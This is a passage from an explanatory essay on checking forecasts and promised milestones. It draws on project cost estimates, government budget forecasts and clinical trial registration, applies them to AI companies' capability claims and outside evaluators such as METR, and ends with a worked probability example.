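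55.5 + 0.77 × (20 − 33.9) = 44.8 days

She still finishes earlier than most, but much later than she thinks.

*Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method predicted the cost and duration of real projects better than the usual alternatives. The evidence from governments is more mixed. Britain applied its allowances to large transport schemes generally, so there are few similar schemes without them to compare. In an early use of the method, engineers reviewed a planned Edinburgh tram line that its promoters expected to cost £320 million. They estimated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The city later built a line along much of the same route for £776 million. One project in five should exceed a budget set at the 80% level, but usually by less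 than this.

Norway has a better record. Since 2000 its government has required outside consultants to review the cost of large public projects before parliament votes on them. Parliament usually sets the budget near the level that the consultants give an 85% chance of being enough, and 32 of the first 40 completed projects (80%) stayed within budget. The consultants mostly analyse each project's own risks, so this is better evidence for outside review than for reference classes.

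Allowances can also change what planners submit. If a promoter knows that the government will add 40%, she can submit £71 million to get a published figure of about £100 million. Project managers may spend an allowance simply because they have it, so Denmark's transport ministry holds part of it centrally.

### Letting someone else make the forecast

Governments forecast their own budgets, and an optimistic forecast lets them avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts in 33 countries with actual outcomes. Forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The forecasts were more optimistic during booms.

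Officials may sincerely expect a boom to last, so optimism alone doesn't prove that they deliberately skewed a forecast. But Frankel found even more bias in countries bound by the euro area's deficit limits. He and Jesse Schreger later found that euro governments already over the limit of 3% of GDP were especially likely to forecast an improvement that didn't come. Forecasting a smaller deficit helps a government appear to comply without changing its budget.

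In Chile, experts rather than politicians set the most important assumptions behind the government's official forecasts. The government depends on revenue from copper, so a minister who expects high copper prices can justify more spending. Since the early 2000s, one panel of experts has estimated the long-run copper price and another the economy's normal capacity. The copper experts submit separate figures, and officials drop the highest and lowest and average the rest. Frankel found no excess optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even in booms. However, copper prices rose unexpectedly during much of the period Frankel studied, which would have made almost any forecast look cautious. The government also kept the right to choose its budget target, and it lowered the target in 2008 and 2009.

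Some countries have created fiscal councils, independent bodies that make or check budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro countries whose budget forecasts came from an independent institution. *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) also linked councils to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. The councils probably don't explain the whole difference, because countries that already want honest budgets may be more likely to create one.

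Independence doesn't remove honest error. Britain made the Office for Budget Responsibility responsible for its official forecasts in 2010, and for years the office predicted a recovery in productivity growth that didn't happen. The office had no election to win, so its mistake was probably honest error (*Y* − *B*).

### Defining the outcome before the trial

A drug trial may measure many outcomes, such as pain, blood pressure and hospital visits. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on each of 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose which outcome to report after seeing the results can therefore often report a success even when the drug is useless.

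Trial registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing outcomes after seeing the results. Before a trial starts, they enter its outcomes in a public register that records the date, and they specify which are primary, meaning the ones that decide whether the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large American trials on heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to declare their outcomes in advance. The drop is what we would expect if researchers had been choosing outcomes after seeing the results, though better ordinary care may also have made new treatments look less impressive.

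Registration works only if someone compares the final report with the register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They found discrepancies that needed a correction in 58 (87%), counting missing minor outcomes as well as missing primary ones. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

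Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which published all five letters it received, wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a trial's original plan can turn out to be wrong. That is true, but the COMPare team accepted any change the researchers had declared in their report. The editors also said, incorrectly, that the team required an exact match in wording.

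Another objection was that register entries can be vague or out of date. This is a better criticism, since the team found a full plan written before the trial for only 29 of the 67 trials and had to rely on the register for the rest. For one trial, it found three different lists of outcomes from the same period. But an unclear entry also prevents readers from knowing what the researchers originally planned, so it is a problem with the trial as well as with the check.

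The *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could make the comparison themselves. Comparing each trial took the team between one and seven hours. The journal's editors made a mistake in one comparison, confusing the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

That mistake shows how exact a definition has to be. A forecaster should fix five things before the result is known.

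| What to fix | In a hepatitis C trial | For OpenAI's research intern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Amount of virus in the blood | Faster research, or tasks completed? The emphasis changed |
| Threshold | Below 15 units per millilitre | No success rate |
| Date | Four weeks after treatment ends | September 2026 |
| Data access | Outsiders can see the plan and results | OpenAI chose which figures to publish |
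| Adjudicator | Someone who can reject the researchers' account | OpenAI |

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety commitments were often too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

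### Outside evaluators at AI companies

METR is the closest thing AI companies have to an outside adjudicator with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

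This access gave outsiders a rare look at what a company privately believed. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the company's doubt.

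A factor of two matters because, under Anthropic's safety policy, progress has "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of its assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

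Anthropic gave a precise number, two, without precisely defining how to measure it. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmark scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. If Anthropic had specified the benchmark, the comparison period and the statistical method beforehand, people would have had less to argue about.

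How far readers can rely on an evaluator also depends on what the company can remove, and on who pays.

| Work in 2026 | Access | Company's power over publication | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot at four companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Could withdraw silently and withhold its own information, but not veto the report | METR's donors |
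| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither | METR's donors |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR's donors |
| Accenture's work at Anthropic, announced in September | Like an employee's | No common standard yet | Anthropic |

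METR doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free computing from AI companies. Transluce does accept employee donations, and its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Accenture is a harder case because it is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

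An evaluator who takes no money may still need the company's goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the organisation sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions, partly to preserve working relationships. The right to leave silently could also bias the published record, because a company that expected a bad review could drop out without readers knowing. Still, no company appears to have controlled METR's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

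METR and the other evaluators mostly assess risks and capabilities. None of them was responsible for deciding whether OpenAI met its research-intern goal, but they could take on such work. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can verify whether it is keeping its safety commitments, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions from the METR staff now working there. For a dated milestone, the evaluator would ideally agree on the test with the company at the start and publish the verdict whether or not the company likes it.

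### Outside questions and published probabilities

Anyone can write a forecasting question about a company's milestone without the company's permission. Metaculus, a website funded by grants and by clients who commission forecasts, publishes questions about AI with detailed criteria, and its staff resolve them. These questions reduce the company's control over the wording, but many still depend on its announcements. For example, an answer to "Will OpenAI announce AGI by 2027?" is a forecast of what OpenAI will declare. A question about a score on a test that someone else runs is much closer to a question about the milestone itself.

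Outsiders have less reason to bias their forecasts, but they also know less. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records said 2.3%, and AI experts said 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

With almost no extra work, companies could publish probabilities instead of phrases like "moderate confidence". Anthropic's roadmap, for example, says it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

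Numerical forecasts also carry more information than verbal ones. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded almost 900,000 forecasts of world events to the few categories that verbal labels allow. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

Managers can still skew a published probability. A company could therefore also give an evaluator its internal forecast, sealed until the deadline, as a dated record of *B*. Managers might skew the sealed number too, but they would gain less because investors wouldn't see it before the deadline.

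### What these remedies cost

People who expect to be graded may promise less. Suppose a laboratory has ten projects with a 90% chance of success and ten with a 50% chance. If it announces all 20, it should expect about six misses. If it announces only the safer ten, it should expect about one. Its record looks better, but the public learns nothing about the ten less certain projects.

Some forecasters stop making forecasts altogether. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies gave investors less information after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. Grading a forecast is much milder than a lawsuit, but a company that publishes clear goals will still look worse than a silent competitor if readers count only misses. Readers should therefore also count the lack of a checkable forecast against a company.

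A fixed goal can also keep people working on the wrong thing. When Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks, it said that broader security improvements would do more good. Forcing it to meet the original date could have made its models less secure. Medical reporting rules offer a compromise by letting researchers change their outcome measures if they disclose and explain the change. A company could do the same with its goals, while graders keep the original goal on the record and mark it as missed or withdrawn.

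Having outsiders check a forecast requires skilled people and access to secrets. It makes most sense for milestones that investors, governments or the public will act on, and much less for a minor product date.

### How to judge a single announcement

Suppose a company announces in January that its AI will be able to do a junior accountant's job by 30 September. The company specifies no test and will decide for itself whether the forecast came true.

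The reader first needs to define an event that could fail to happen, such as "by 30 September, the AI completes 80% of a random sample of monthly accounts without a serious error, as judged by outside accountants". The company may have meant something easier, so she also keeps its original wording and treats "the company declares success" as a separate event.

Next she looks for a reference class. She finds 40 earlier announcements in which AI companies promised a new capability six to twelve months ahead. Under a strict reading, 16 of them came true on time, so her starting estimate is 40%. With only 40 cases, that estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points.

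She then adjusts for private knowledge. The company surely knows more than she does, but so did the companies in the reference class, so she changes her estimate only for evidence that sets this case apart. This company has let outsiders try a working prototype. In the reference class, companies had done so in 12 of the 16 successes and 9 of the 24 failures. Since 12 of those 21 cases succeeded, she raises her estimate to 57%.

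Control can move the estimate either way. She imagines 100 cases like this one, of which 57 would succeed and 43 would fail. The company has moved an unusually large number of engineers to the project, and she guesses that this would rescue 6 of the 43. But the company can also change its priorities, and she guesses that it would abandon 3 of the 57. That leaves 60 successes. (If success depends mainly on one decision, such as whether a regulator grants access to real accounts, a separate conditional forecast for each decision would be clearer.)

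Finally, she estimates a 95% chance that the company will declare success if the AI passes her test. If the AI fails, she thinks the chance is still 35%, because the announcement was vague and the company itself judges the result.

| In 100 such cases | Company declares success | Company doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI passes her test | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| The AI fails her test | 14 | 26 | 40 |
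| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

She therefore forecasts a 60% chance that the event happens and a 71% chance that the company declares success. If the company declares success, the chance that the AI would really pass is 57 out of 71, or about 80%. If an outside adjudicator wrongly passed only 5% of failures, a declaration of success would be right 57 times out of 59, or about 97% of the time.

The 35% is the hardest number to estimate, because Anthropic's roadmap had only two misses on the strict reading, too few to estimate a rate from. If it were 10% instead, a declaration would be right about 93% of the time, and if it were 70%, about 67% of the time.

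The forecaster should write down two forecasts in January, one for whether the AI will work and one for whether the company will declare success, and score them separately. If the company declares success in September but outside accountants find that the AI fails, her Brier penalty is 0.36 for the first forecast and 0.08 for the second.
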